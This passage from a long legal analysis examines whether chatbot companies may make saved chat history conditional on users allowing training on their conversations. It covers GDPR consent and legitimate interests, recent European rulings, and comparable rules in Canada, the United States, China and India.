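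Storage is more complicated when it involves health data. The nurse who asked for a sick-leave letter told the chatbot her diagnosis, which is special category data that the GDPR protects more strictly. The company cannot rely on a contract to process such data, so it needs explicit consent unless another exception applies. She could give that consent by, for example, actively confirming a statement. The company could fairly make it a condition of saving her letter, because the feature needs the data. The EDPB applies the same reasoning in its guidelines to an airline that asks about a passenger's health to arrange assistance. The company would still have to request consent for training separately and make it optional.

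The company could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to alternatives. It might sell a plan with history and email access but no training. That would help if the price were low enough to leave people a real choice, although the EDPB would also ask why there was no free version. Temporary chats would not help much because they lack the features at issue. The company might also point to competitors. The Italian court would probably have found them relevant, but the EDPB would not.

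Whether refusing causes detriment depends on the user. The nurse would lose her saved letters and the email search, much like the loss in the lifestyle app example, while her colleague would lose almost nothing. Some users may be happy to allow training even if no feature depended on it. Their consent might be free in the ordinary sense, but the company's records would look the same for them as for the nurse. Because the company has to prove that consent was free, tying features to training makes even the willing users' consent hard to defend.

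The company has a stronger case on market power. People join Facebook because their friends are there, but a chatbot works just as well if nobody they know uses it, and there are several good ones, so it is easier to leave. This argument is weaker when one company runs both the assistant and the user's inbox, because a rival assistant may not be able to search that inbox as easily. Consent can also be invalid even if the company isn't dominant.

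The single switch is also not granular enough, because a user who wants history cannot agree to storage without also agreeing to training, although the company could easily ask about each. Under Recital 43, this creates a second presumption that consent is not freely given. A paid plan would not necessarily remove that presumption, because users of the free plan would still face one request for several purposes.

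Emails can also contain other people's data, a problem that redesigning the switch would not solve. Under Article 4(11), people consent to the use of data relating to themselves. If the nurse asks the assistant to summarise an email about her sister's divorce, her consent does not cover her sister's data. To train on the resulting chat, a company would need another legal basis for using that data or would have to filter it out.

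The last test is withdrawal. The nurse can turn the switch off as easily as she turned it on, but she then loses her history and email access. In the EDPB's view, withdrawing consent must not lower the level of service, and if it does, the consent was never valid.

The consent in this example therefore very probably fails. The company would find the failures on conditionality and granularity hardest to answer, and the granularity failure does not depend on the EDPB's disputed view of fees. The company could remove most of the difficulty by providing one switch for history and email and another for training. The training switch would be off by default and would not affect the other. To keep some incentive, the company might offer people who allow training early access to a new function. The EDPB accepted a comparable arrangement in its example of a magazine that gave readers on its mailing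 list an early chance to buy make-up, because the products would soon be available to everyone.

### Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

A company can find and delete a stored chat, but the chat's effect on a trained model is harder to remove. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each conversation changes many of them very slightly, and its effects are mixed with those of millions of other conversations. The nurse's influence is even harder to trace if her preference for a warmer letter helped to train a reward model, which then helped to train the chatbot.

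The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without her chat, which could mean repeating months of work for one person. Faster "unlearning" methods adjust a finished model to behave roughly as if it had never been trained on certain data, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. The simplest option is to leave the existing model unchanged and exclude her chat from the next one's training data.

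If the original consent was valid, that last option may be enough. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the company does not have to undo lawful training. It must stop using the chat for further training and delete its copy, unless it has another lawful reason to keep it. A saved chat could therefore remain in the user's history, which serves a separate purpose. It is less clear how withdrawal affects the finished model. If the model can reproduce the nurse's ward and diagnosis, the company is arguably still processing her data each time the model runs. If the model has only become slightly more likely to write warm letters, it retains little personal data to which a withdrawal could apply.

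Consent is not invalid just because training is hard to reverse, since the law already accepts that withdrawal works mainly for the future. But that difficulty does affect what the company must tell people before they consent. The CJEU held in Planet49 that users must get information that lets them easily determine the consequences of consenting. If a company tells users they can change their mind at any time, but not that a trained model will stay as it is, it leaves out a consequence that many of them would care about.

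If the consent was invalid from the start, as it probably was in the example of the single switch, the company is in a much worse position because Article 7(3) does not protect the earlier training. The company would have to delete the data it collected on the basis of that consent, and the EDPB's guidelines do not allow it to switch retrospectively to legitimate interests to justify the training. It is less certain whether a regulator would also order changes to the model. That would presumably depend on how much personal data remained in it and how much a remedy would cost. An advertising company in the same position could delete its user profiles and start again for far less than the cost of rebuilding a model.

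Consent can also become outdated without anyone withdrawing it. The EDPB sets no general time limit, but it requires new consent if the processing changes considerably and suggests one year is appropriate for behavioural advertising. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years when users allow training, long enough to train several generations of models. A company relying on consent could reduce both problems by asking again periodically and by waiting a few weeks before training on a new chat, so people who quickly change their minds can still keep the chat out of the model.

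## Can companies in Europe train on chats without asking for consent?

Often they can, at least for ordinary chats. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data to pursue a legitimate interest that the user's own interests and rights do not outweigh. In November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority accepted this legal basis for training a model on everyday conversations, but required explicit consent for conversations about health, religion and similar matters. A single chat can easily contain both kinds of material, so companies that rely on legitimate interest may still need consent.

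### When the switch records an objection

A company that relies on legitimate interests rather than consent can start training on chats without asking, and a user who turns the training switch off is objecting to it. The Planet49 ruling on pre-ticked boxes doesn't apply in that case, because the company doesn't claim that users agreed.

For Gemini users covered by EU or UK law, Google relies on consent for some uses of data and legitimate interests for others, according to its August 2026 list of legal bases. It relies on consent for Memory, for Voice Match, and for using audio and Gemini Live recordings to improve its services. It relies on legitimate interests when it uses other Gemini data, including typed chats, to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Google's examples are using chats to make replies safer and more accurate, and training new models to handle particular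 kinds of request. Its legal basis for answering users' questions is its contract with them.

The transcript of a dictated chat falls under legitimate interests too, although it can reveal a diagnosis just as well as the recording.

Legitimate interests can also cover people who never used the chatbot, such as the nurse's sister, because this legal basis does not require anyone's permission. Google relies on it when Gemini summarises an email from someone the user knows. Training on that email goes much further, and the Irish regulator has since objected to it.

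Companies that use this basis still have to tell people what they are doing, including which interests they are pursuing. Constantin cites a 2025 CJEU ruling that the duty to inform applies when a company collects the data, whether or not a later recipient can identify anyone. OpenAI therefore can't justify not telling users about its human reviewers by saying that the reviewers see no usernames.

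### The three steps of the assessment

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to carry out a three-step assessment, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission defines in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The company has to consider what the interest is, whether the processing is necessary, and how the interest balances against people's interests and rights, particularly those of children. The Irish regulator's view matters more than most because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. At its request, the EDPB explained in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, how the three steps apply to AI models.

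The interest must be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users, so chatbot companies should have little trouble meeting these requirements.

Necessity is harder to establish. The company must show that training on personal data serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would work as well. It must also limit how much data it uses. A critic could point out that companies already leave business customers' chats out of training and still build good models, and that GitHub improved Copilot with data from Microsoft's own staff. The critic could add that companies could pay people to write conversations, or train only on the chats of users who opt in. The companies can reply that these alternatives may not work as well, because paid writers may not produce the half-finished, badly worded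 requests that real users type, and the people who opt in may be few and unusual. These replies are reasonable, but they are claims about model quality, and a company would have to support them with evidence.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the effects on users. The EDPB considers how sensitive the data is, what the company does with it and the possible consequences, such as a model repeating personal details to a stranger. It also considers what users can reasonably expect, which depends on their relationship with the company, the kind of service and the setting in which they shared the data. Mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to show that users expect it.

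Chat users deal directly with the company, unlike someone whose old blog a developer has copied from the web, so it is more plausible that they expect some use of their data. But people also confide in chatbots, and a person who expects software to "learn" from a conversation may not expect a contractor to read it.

Safeguards can tip a close balance in the company's favour, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include removing or replacing identifying details, leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason before training starts.

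act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*, a summary of the Belgian authority's year, describes proper documentation of these assessments as a recurring concern in the authority's AI investigations. A company that can't show how it weighed users' interests will struggle to defend the result.

### The Belgian decision of November 2026

The Belgian case began with a complaint that the company behind an app for creating personalised AI chatbots had no valid legal basis for using people's data to train and run them. Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), published its decision on 17 November 2026. Its summary, *L’APD ordonnne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD*, does not name the company.

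The authority's Litigation Chamber, which decides such cases, assessed ordinary and special category conversations separately. For ordinary conversations, it found that the company had a legitimate interest in optimising its model to make replies more coherent and exchanges more relevant, and that training on conversations was necessary for this. It also found that chatbot users can reasonably expect such training and that the company had several safeguards. It therefore considered the training on ordinary conversations lawful.

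The company needed users' explicit consent for special category data and did not have it. The authority's definition covers direct statements about health, sexual orientation or religion, as well as information from which someone could infer them.

The company had also told users too little about how it used either kind of conversation, though it corrected its privacy policy for ordinary data during the proceedings. The lack of explanation is in slight tension with the finding on expectations, because users are less likely to expect a use that the company has not properly explained. The authority could answer that people assume chatbots learn from conversations whatever the policy contains, but its summary mentions no evidence on whether they do.

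The authority reprimanded the company and ordered it to correct, within four months, its training on special category conversations and the information it gives users about that training. It must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two that it fails to correct in time. If it ignored both for a year after the deadline, it would owe €730,000, which could ruin a small app but would matter little to a large developer. The announced measures do not include deleting the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepts that regulators can order deletion after unlawful training, if it is proportionate.

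The decision was not yet final in early December, because the parties had 30 days to appeal. The Brussels Market Court has overruled the authority on legitimate interests before. In December 2025, it annulled the authority's reprimands over a marketing campaign that offered health screenings to particular age groups, holding that the campaign met the conditions for legitimate interests (PPC Land, *Belgian court overturns data fine in direct marketing ruling*). If the complainants challenge the finding on ordinary chats, that precedent would probably help the company, but it would help much less with the missing explicit consent.

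### Why sensitive chats are hard to separate

The Belgian authority's distinction works only if a company can tell the two kinds of conversation apart. This is easy when the nurse types her diagnosis. But a man who asks for a restaurant for his husband's birthday also reveals his sexual orientation, and a question about what to eat before sunrise during Ramadan suggests a religion. The CJEU has interpreted sensitive data broadly enough to include such inferences, holding in a 2022 Lithuanian case that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

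Automated filters help, but they miss some sensitive chats and wrongly remove some ordinary ones. In a hypothetical set of a million chats, 100,000 contain special category data, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The company then removes 95,000 sensitive chats and 45,000 ordinary ones, but 5,000 sensitive chats remain in the training data. A better filter would leave fewer, but to leave none, it would have to be perfect or so strict that it discarded many useful conversations.

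In its Meta judgment, the CJEU held that the ban on processing special category data can cover a whole dataset even if only one item in it is sensitive. The ban covers the whole set when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

A German court has applied this reasoning to a chatbot. de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026) describes the Cologne Regional Court's judgment of 17 September 2026 on My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat that runs on ChatGPT. A federation of consumer organisations had sued Snap, Snapchat's owner, for choosing advertisements based on what people typed. Snap argued that it did not want sensitive data and that users who shared it anyway were forcing it on the company.

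The court rejected this argument because the ban doesn't depend on what the company intends. My AI greeted new users by inviting them to ask all sorts of questions. Snap's advice not to share sensitive information was on a sub-page that most would never read, and the court did not treat it as a prohibition. Because Snap had no explicit consent, the ban applied even where sensitive and ordinary data arrived together. The court added that pressing "ok" on a notice before first use was not consent. Snap also could not rely on legitimate interests, because it had not told users about them when it collected the data. Snap faces up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, according to Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*.

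The case was about advertising, and the many teenagers among Snapchat's users counted against Snap. Neither point affects the main reasoning on special category data, which would apply equally to training. Google, for example, warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want Google to use to improve its services. The Cologne judges would presumably not see this warning as a solution either. Google's list of legal bases has no separate entry for special category data in typed chats.

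The Cologne approach is difficult to reconcile with the Belgian one. If the ban covers mixed data as a whole, a company cannot train on ordinary chats until it has reliably removed the sensitive ones. The Belgian authority seems to assume that companies can do this. A court might accept a very good filter as sufficient separation, but the CJEU's wording about separating data at the time of collection makes that hard to argue.

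The safest solution is to ask for explicit consent before training on any of a user's chats. A company could instead ask only about sensitive chats and filter them out for people who refuse, but then any sensitive chat the filter misses is used without permission. Either way, the company is asking for consent again, and that consent has to be freely given. If the nurse loses her saved letters by refusing, the company again faces the problem of tying consent to a product feature.

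### Public posts and private messages

Companies that favour legitimate interests often cite a more lenient ruling from another Cologne court. On 23 May 2025, the city's Higher Regional Court refused a regional consumer organisation's request for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a summary examination, the court found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests and had no equally effective but less intrusive way to reach its goal. It took into account that search engines could find the posts anyway, and that Meta had informed users and let them object or make their posts private.

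The court dealt only with public posts. This matters a lot in the last step of the assessment, because people who post publicly expect strangers to read what they write. The GDPR's exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves could also cover a user who writes about her illness on an open profile, but it does not cover her questions to a chatbot about that illness. The ruling supports the view that training is a legitimate interest and that large amounts of real text can be necessary for it, but it offers little guidance on what chatbot users can expect.

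The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, deals with AI agents that people connect to their email or direct messages. Several large technology companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools drew from private messages. They committed not to do so after what the regulator calls extensive engagement. The regulator did not name the companies.

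It described training on private communications as a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and as "not compliant with the GDPR". The nurse's case illustrates its concern about non-users. When she connects her inbox, the agent can read everything her sister, friends and manager have written to her. They probably don't know she uses an agent, so they have no reason to object and may not know whom to object to.

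The regulator was less specific about special category data. It said companies may not use this data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", and several have committed not to use it at all. Talks on this and other issues continue. The regulator also reminded people that they can opt out of training and encouraged them to read companies' policies. That advice implies it still accepts opt-out training on at least some other personal data.

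These commitments came from the regulator's supervision work, which relies on voluntary engagement and often happens before a product launches. This can be quicker than a formal inquiry, and it changed the companies' plans before they had trained on the messages. The drawback is that there is no published decision with detailed reasoning, and no court has tested the regulator's position. It is unclear, for instance, whether the commitments cover an email that a user copies into the chat by hand.

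A company can keep private messages out of training much more easily than health data. Its system records when an agent opens an inbox, so the company can exclude that whole conversation without interpreting its contents. The company also has a harder time explaining why email access should depend on allowing training, since it has no right to train on the emails.

### What it costs to object

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object, on grounds that relate to their particular situation, when a company relies on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override theirs. The right is unconditional only for direct marketing.

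A training switch that anyone can turn off without giving a reason therefore gives users more than Article 21 requires. If the law does not require the switch, a company could argue that it may decide which features depend on leaving it on. The rules that make tied consent suspect, Article 7(4) and recitals 42 and 43, have no direct counterpart for objections.

The argument has a weakness, because a company that relies on legitimate interests will usually want its opt-out to count as a safeguard in the balancing step, and the EDPB gives weight to an opt-out that is unconditional. If the nurse can refuse training only by giving up her chat history and email search, her opt-out is substantially conditional and should count for less. The tie may then decide a close case against the company, which would make the training unlawful even for users who never tried to object.

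The nurse may also have a good objection under Article 21, since her chats contain her diagnosis. Article 12 requires companies to act on objections free of charge and to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. Charging her a fee to stop the training would clearly breach Article 12. Taking away a feature can easily deter people in the same way, though it is not literally a fee.

Two general duties also count against using a single switch for chat history and training. Companies must process data fairly, and the EDPB's guidance on data protection by design treats users' autonomy, and not locking them in unfairly, as parts of fairness. Under Article 25, companies must also build data protection into their products and, by default, use only the data that each purpose needs. A single switch makes this difficult, because everyone who wants to save chats also supplies training data.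 OpenAI has kept the two settings separate since 2024, so a company could not easily argue that separating them is impractical. These standards are broad, so a regulator would have to argue the case on its facts, whereas a company relying on consent starts with a presumption against it.

Besides turning off Keep Activity, Gemini users who have a legal right to object can submit a request through Google's Help Center. Google does not state there whether people whose objections succeed keep their history and connected apps. If they do, tying those features to training mainly affected people who didn't know about the form, much as it did with ChatGPT in 2023. A regulator could then reasonably ask why people lose features when they refuse through the easy setting but not when they use the obscure form.

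How a company presents the choice matters too. According to de lege data, the court in the Snapchat case also criticized pre-ticked advertising preferences that Snap described as a way to exercise the right to object.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU is considering amending the GDPR to say that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

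The proposal was not law in December 2026. The European Parliament still needs to adopt a position before it can negotiate with the member states and the Commission. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this should happen in February 2027. It also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' text. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October.

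The member states' version would add an Article 88 bis that would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. People disagree about how much that would change. In *AI*, a statement from the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, founder Max Schrems calls the plan a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that the text would automatically treat companies' interests as overriding, and that the promised safeguards, such as the right to object, already exist. Cornelißen (2026) is more cautious in *Daten-Omnibus*, arguing that many companies already rely on legitimate interests and that they would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, because the provision cited in the new article requires it.

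Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the law better, since a legitimate interest under the GDPR has always had to pass a balancing test. But noyb is right that repeating an existing right adds no protection. Regulators might also find it harder to rule against AI training in the balancing step once the law names it as a legitimate purpose.

The proposal could make more difference to special category data. Cornelißen describes a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data unintentionally. A company that found such data would have to delete it. If that were technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

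This could free a company like the one in the Belgian case from asking for explicit consent, but only if what people tell a chatbot about their health counts as incidental. A company can argue that it never asked for the nurse's diagnosis. But it knows that many users will talk about their health, and the Cologne court has already declined to treat Snap as a passive recipient of such disclosures to My AI.

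## How do other countries' laws treat tied consent?

Canada, South Korea, China and India all limit companies' ability to demand more consent than they need, and Canadian regulators have applied that principle to ChatGPT's saved history. American law is more permissive, mainly because it often lets a company use data without consent, in which case the rules on what makes consent valid don't apply.

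### Bans on demanding more than a service needs

Canada's federal *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000) forbids organisations to make a product or service conditional on consent to uses of data "beyond that required to fulfil the explicitly specified, and legitimate purposes" (Principle 4.3.3). This is an outright ban, whereas the GDPR treats such a condition as an important factor in judging whether consent is free.

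Because the wording ties the data to the company's stated purposes rather than to the service the customer receives, a chatbot company could list training as one of its purposes and argue that it needs the chats for training. The regulators' guidelines close this gap by making the test whether the use is integral to the service.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act bars companies from refusing goods or services because a person won't agree to something optional or to the collection of more than the minimum data. Article 16 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, similarly bars companies from refusing a product or service because someone withholds or withdraws consent, unless they need the data to provide it.

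Both laws clearly cover a chatbot that locks out everyone who refuses training, but they are harder to apply when only one feature depends on consent. If the chatbot still works but no longer saves chats, the company can argue that it has not denied anyone the service. A regulator could reply that saved history is a separate service, which is plausible for the nurse who reuses her letters every month.

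India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free and "unconditional", and limits it to the data necessary for the specified purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks to process a user's data for consultations and to read her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent is valid only for the consultations. This approach could let the nurse accept a chatbot company's combined request and keep her history without giving the company the right to train on her chats. The company could still argue, as in Canada, that training is a specified purpose and needs the data. Under rules India issued in November 2025, the consent provisions take effect in May 2027.

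### What Canadian regulators decided about ChatGPT

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early versions of ChatGPT. In *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), they accepted that training on chats served a legitimate need and that its benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI did not have valid consent.

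OpenAI argued that people consented by typing information into ChatGPT after the company had notified them that it might review and train on their chats. The investigators found that account holders saw this notice only once, when they signed up, and that people without an account saw it after sending their first prompt. Some chats contained sensitive information, and many early users did not expect OpenAI to train on what they wrote. The regulators concluded that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, meaning that users actively agree.

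The regulators also found that training was useful to OpenAI but not integral to the service, so OpenAI had to give users a choice. Until April 2024, ChatGPT tied chat history to training. The regulators called this "forced action", a deceptive design in which users have to accept something unnecessary to keep something they want. OpenAI also had an opt-out form, but the regulators thought the loss of history might have discouraged some people from opting out at all.

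OpenAI told the investigators that a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. The regulators did not accept this as a reliable measure of what people wanted, because many users didn't know about the training and others would have lost their chat history by refusing. Their reasoning is sound, because the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining users were willing.

This decision is more directly relevant to chatbots than the European cases on lotteries and social networks, but the regulators treated the tie as one reason the opt-out was inadequate and did not find a separate breach of Principle 4.3.3.

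For later models, the federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent, which a company infers from the circumstances without an active "yes". The commissioner gave three main reasons: OpenAI had a better filter for personal details, it had promised clearer notices, and the public now knew more about how companies train chatbots. The first reason depends on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had refused to let the investigators examine its systems. In one test, the filter caught 98–99% of personal information and wrongly flagged 3–6% of other text, after some training on the benchmark used.

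Under PIPEDA, implied consent lets OpenAI leave the training switch on by default, which would not count as consent under the CJEU's Planet49 ruling. PIPEDA gives the example of a form with a box to tick if you don't want a company to pass on your name and address. People who leave the box empty are assumed to agree. But Principle 4.3.3 makes no exception for implied consent, so OpenAI presumably could not tie chat history to training again.

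Unlike the federal commissioner, the regulators in British Columbia and Alberta made no finding on whether OpenAI's new measures made its use of chats lawful. They left the complaint unresolved because of the data OpenAI had copied from the web. Quebec's regulator also considers the consent issue unresolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*.

### A stricter ban with wider exceptions

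The Canadian government wants to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with *Bill C-36*, which would forbid companies to require consent to any use of data "beyond what is necessary to provide the product or service". This would close the gap in Principle 4.3.3, because a company could no longer justify requiring consent to training by adding training to its list of purposes.

The same bill would make it easier to train without consent. A company could use personal data without asking if its legitimate interest outweighed any foreseeable harm to the person, a reasonable person would expect the use, and the company did not aim to influence that person's behaviour. It would first have to carry out a privacy impact assessment and take reasonable steps to reduce the harm. The bill does not allow companies to rely on implied consent for such activities, so OpenAI might have to replace the implied consent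 that the commissioner accepted with a documented assessment.

Another exception covers internal research, analysis and development with de-identified data. The bill counts data as de-identified when it no longer identifies a person directly, even if some risk of identification remains. A company that removed names from chats could argue that training falls under this exception and needs no consent. The ban on tying would then have little effect, since it applies only when a company requires consent.

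The Canadian government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The House of Commons had not yet debated it that summer (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026), and it was still pending in September (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). The proposed penalties go up to 3% of a company's global revenue.

### When American states require consent

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people opt out of the sale of their data and of its "sharing", which means disclosing it to other companies for targeted advertising. A chatbot company that trains its own model on chats does neither. Californians therefore have no general right under the CCPA to refuse training, and a company needs their consent only in some cases.

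The regulations of California's privacy agency, CPPA (2026), allow a company to use data for purposes that people reasonably expect, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. In both cases the use must be necessary and proportionate. For any other purpose, the company needs consent.

What people reasonably expect depends partly on their relationship with the company, the kind of data, and how clearly the company has explained its plans. Whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one depends partly on how closely it relates to those expectations. In the regulations' examples, using data to fix errors in a service the customer asked for has a strong link to the original purpose, while using data from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition has a weak one.

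Training the next version of a chatbot falls between those examples. The company can argue that it is improving the same service and told users so. The nurse could reply that she shared her diagnosis to get a letter written and had no idea a contractor might read it. The regulations support her point about the contractor, because people may not expect a company to pass their data to a contractor whose role isn't apparent to them.

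A company that clearly announces it trains on chats can more easily show that users expect this, and therefore that it doesn't need their consent. The Canadian commissioner reasoned similarly about implied consent. It makes sense that expectations change as people learn more, but under this reasoning a company can also weaken the case for asking people by telling them often enough what it does.

Colorado's Privacy Act likewise requires consent for uses that are neither necessary for nor compatible with the purposes a company has specified. It also requires consent for sensitive data, including a health diagnosis. California instead gives people a right to limit certain uses of sensitive data. The nurse is therefore better protected in Colorado, at least on paper. But Colorado's law does not restrict internal research to improve or develop products, and a chatbot company could argue that training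 counts as such research.

Colorado's rules on valid consent are close to the GDPR's. Consent is not freely given if a contract depends on it and the company does not need the data to provide what it promised. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent.

### How companies have to present the choice

When California requires consent, its regulations are unusually specific about the design of the request. Choosing the more private option must not take longer or be harder than choosing the less private one. A pop-up that offers only "Accept All" and "More Information" breaks this rule because accepting takes one step and refusing takes several. A "yes" button that is larger or brighter than the "no" button also breaks it.

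Staying silent, closing a pop-up or accepting general terms does not count as consent. A switch labelled only "on" and "off" is confusing unless the company explains what the labels mean. Consent obtained through a dark pattern, a design that substantially impairs people's ability to choose, is not legally valid. This can apply even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone.

Anthropic's 2025 prompt would probably have had trouble meeting these standards, because its switch was pre-set to allow training, so refusing took one more step than accepting. But this matters only if California law required Anthropic to get consent, and Anthropic could argue that consent wasn't required because users reasonably expected the training.

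The regulations also restrict bundling. In their example, an app needs the user's location to find cheap petrol nearby. The company may not ask for a single consent that covers both this use and selling the location to data brokers. It must ask separately about the sale, because otherwise people would have to accept an incompatible use to get the service they expected.

A chatbot that saves history only for users who allow training has the same structure, since history requires storage but not training. The company must ask about training separately if it is incompatible with the reason people shared their chats. Otherwise, training needs no consent and the bundling rule does not apply. Whether the tie is lawful therefore depends mainly on what users can reasonably expect.

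Under an older copy of California's regulations (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 7028*), if someone who has opted out of the sale or sharing of their data tries to use a product that requires it, the company may tell them so and ask them to opt back in. The request must still meet the design rules, including the one on bundling.

### Discounts for sharing chats

California forbids companies to retaliate against people who use their rights under the CCPA, for example by charging them more or giving them worse service. A large exception lets a company charge a different price or offer a different level of service if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the company.

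A company may also pay people for letting it collect, keep, sell or share their data. It may enroll them only if they opt in after it explains the terms, and they can leave at any time. The terms must not be unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious. The company may not preselect the option to join or display it more prominently than the option to stay out.

Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month, or $15 for subscribers who let the company keep their chats and train on them. The company estimates that these chats are worth $60 million a year and come from 10 million people. That averages $6 per person a year, or 50 cents a month, so a $5 monthly discount looks hard to justify. The company would need a higher estimate or a smaller discount.

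The result depends heavily on the method, and California lets companies choose among several. One is the average value of a person's data, as in this example. Another is the marginal value, what the company would lose without that one person's data. For model training, the marginal value is close to zero, because removing one subscriber's chats from a dataset of millions would hardly change the model. A company could use the average to defend a discount, while a critic could use the marginal value to argue that even 50 cents is too much.

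How far these rules apply to training is uncertain. The ban on retaliation protects people who use a CCPA right, and the CCPA generally gives no right to refuse to let a company train its own model. The rules on incentives fit better because they cover payments for keeping data, which a company must do to train on it. They also cover differences in service, so the loss of saved history might count. In that case, California would treat the tied feature much like a discount and ask whether its value is reasonably related to the value of the data.

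### Changing the terms later

Companies may want to start training on years of conversations they already hold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, addressed this in a technology blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). It warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or privacy policy, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). Lawyers writing for Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) concluded that updating a privacy policy may no longer be enough notice.

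The FTC cited its case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The agency had accused the company of changing its privacy policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with third parties.

This principle covers hidden changes, and neither Anthropic nor GitHub hid its recent change. The 2024 warning would also pose little risk to a company that openly ties history to training from the start. The FTC might have a better case against a company that attracted users with free history and later required them to allow training in order to keep it, since those users would have built up their archives under different terms.

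The FTC's 2024 warning was a blog post and never had the force of a regulation. The agency has had new leadership since 2025, and its actions since then have been mixed. In September 2025, it ordered several chatbot companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain, among other things, how they use information from people's conversations. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. The principle behind the warning probably still holds, because it comes from an older law and the Gateway case, but it is less certain how eagerly the FTC would enforce it against an AI company.

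PIPEDA is stricter about new purposes. Unless the law requires the new use, an organisation using existing data for a purpose it had not previously identified must first state that purpose and obtain consent, so a prominent announcement alone would not be enough.

### China's rules for human-like chatbots

China has gone further than the other countries by directly regulating training on conversations with certain chatbots. Its interim measures on human-like AI services cover products that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication. They would clearly cover an AI companion, but probably not an assistant that only drafts letters. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China.

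The draft, published on 27 December 2025, required providers to get separate consent from each user before training on their interactions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called this the draft's most burdensome operational requirement. China adopted the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. They took effect on 15 July, as Duball also reports.

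The final version may be stricter than the draft. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, summarises it as prohibiting providers from training on interaction data or sensitive personal information, and mentions no exception for users who consent. The exception may have been removed, or the summary may simply have left it out. GMT8 Press describes a clause that bars providers from supplying interaction data without explicit consent or another legal basis, but this appears to concern giving the data to others.

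Tying consent to a feature looks unlawful on either reading. If the ban is absolute, a companion app cannot train on the chats even if its users consent. If separate consent is still an option, the app would have to ask for consent to training separately, so a single switch for history and training would not be enough.

### Saved history in exchange for training under four laws

In the following comparison, a general-purpose chatbot saves a user's history only if the user allows training. The company has explained this clearly since launch. Users who refuse can still chat, and the company does not sell or share their data.

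| Law | Does training need consent? | May the company tie history to it? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, PIPEDA | Yes, express or implied | Very probably not | Regulators criticised the same tie at OpenAI, but without finding a separate breach of Principle 4.3.3 |
| California, CCPA | Only if training is outside users' expectations and incompatible with the context | Not if it needs consent; otherwise probably yes | The bundling rule is clear; whether training is compatible is arguable |
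| United States, FTC Act | Not in general | Probably yes | There is no general ban on tying; a later change to the terms could be unfair |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | Yes, unless another legal basis applies | Not if losing history counts as a refusal of service | The ban on refusing service is clear; its application to one feature is arguable |

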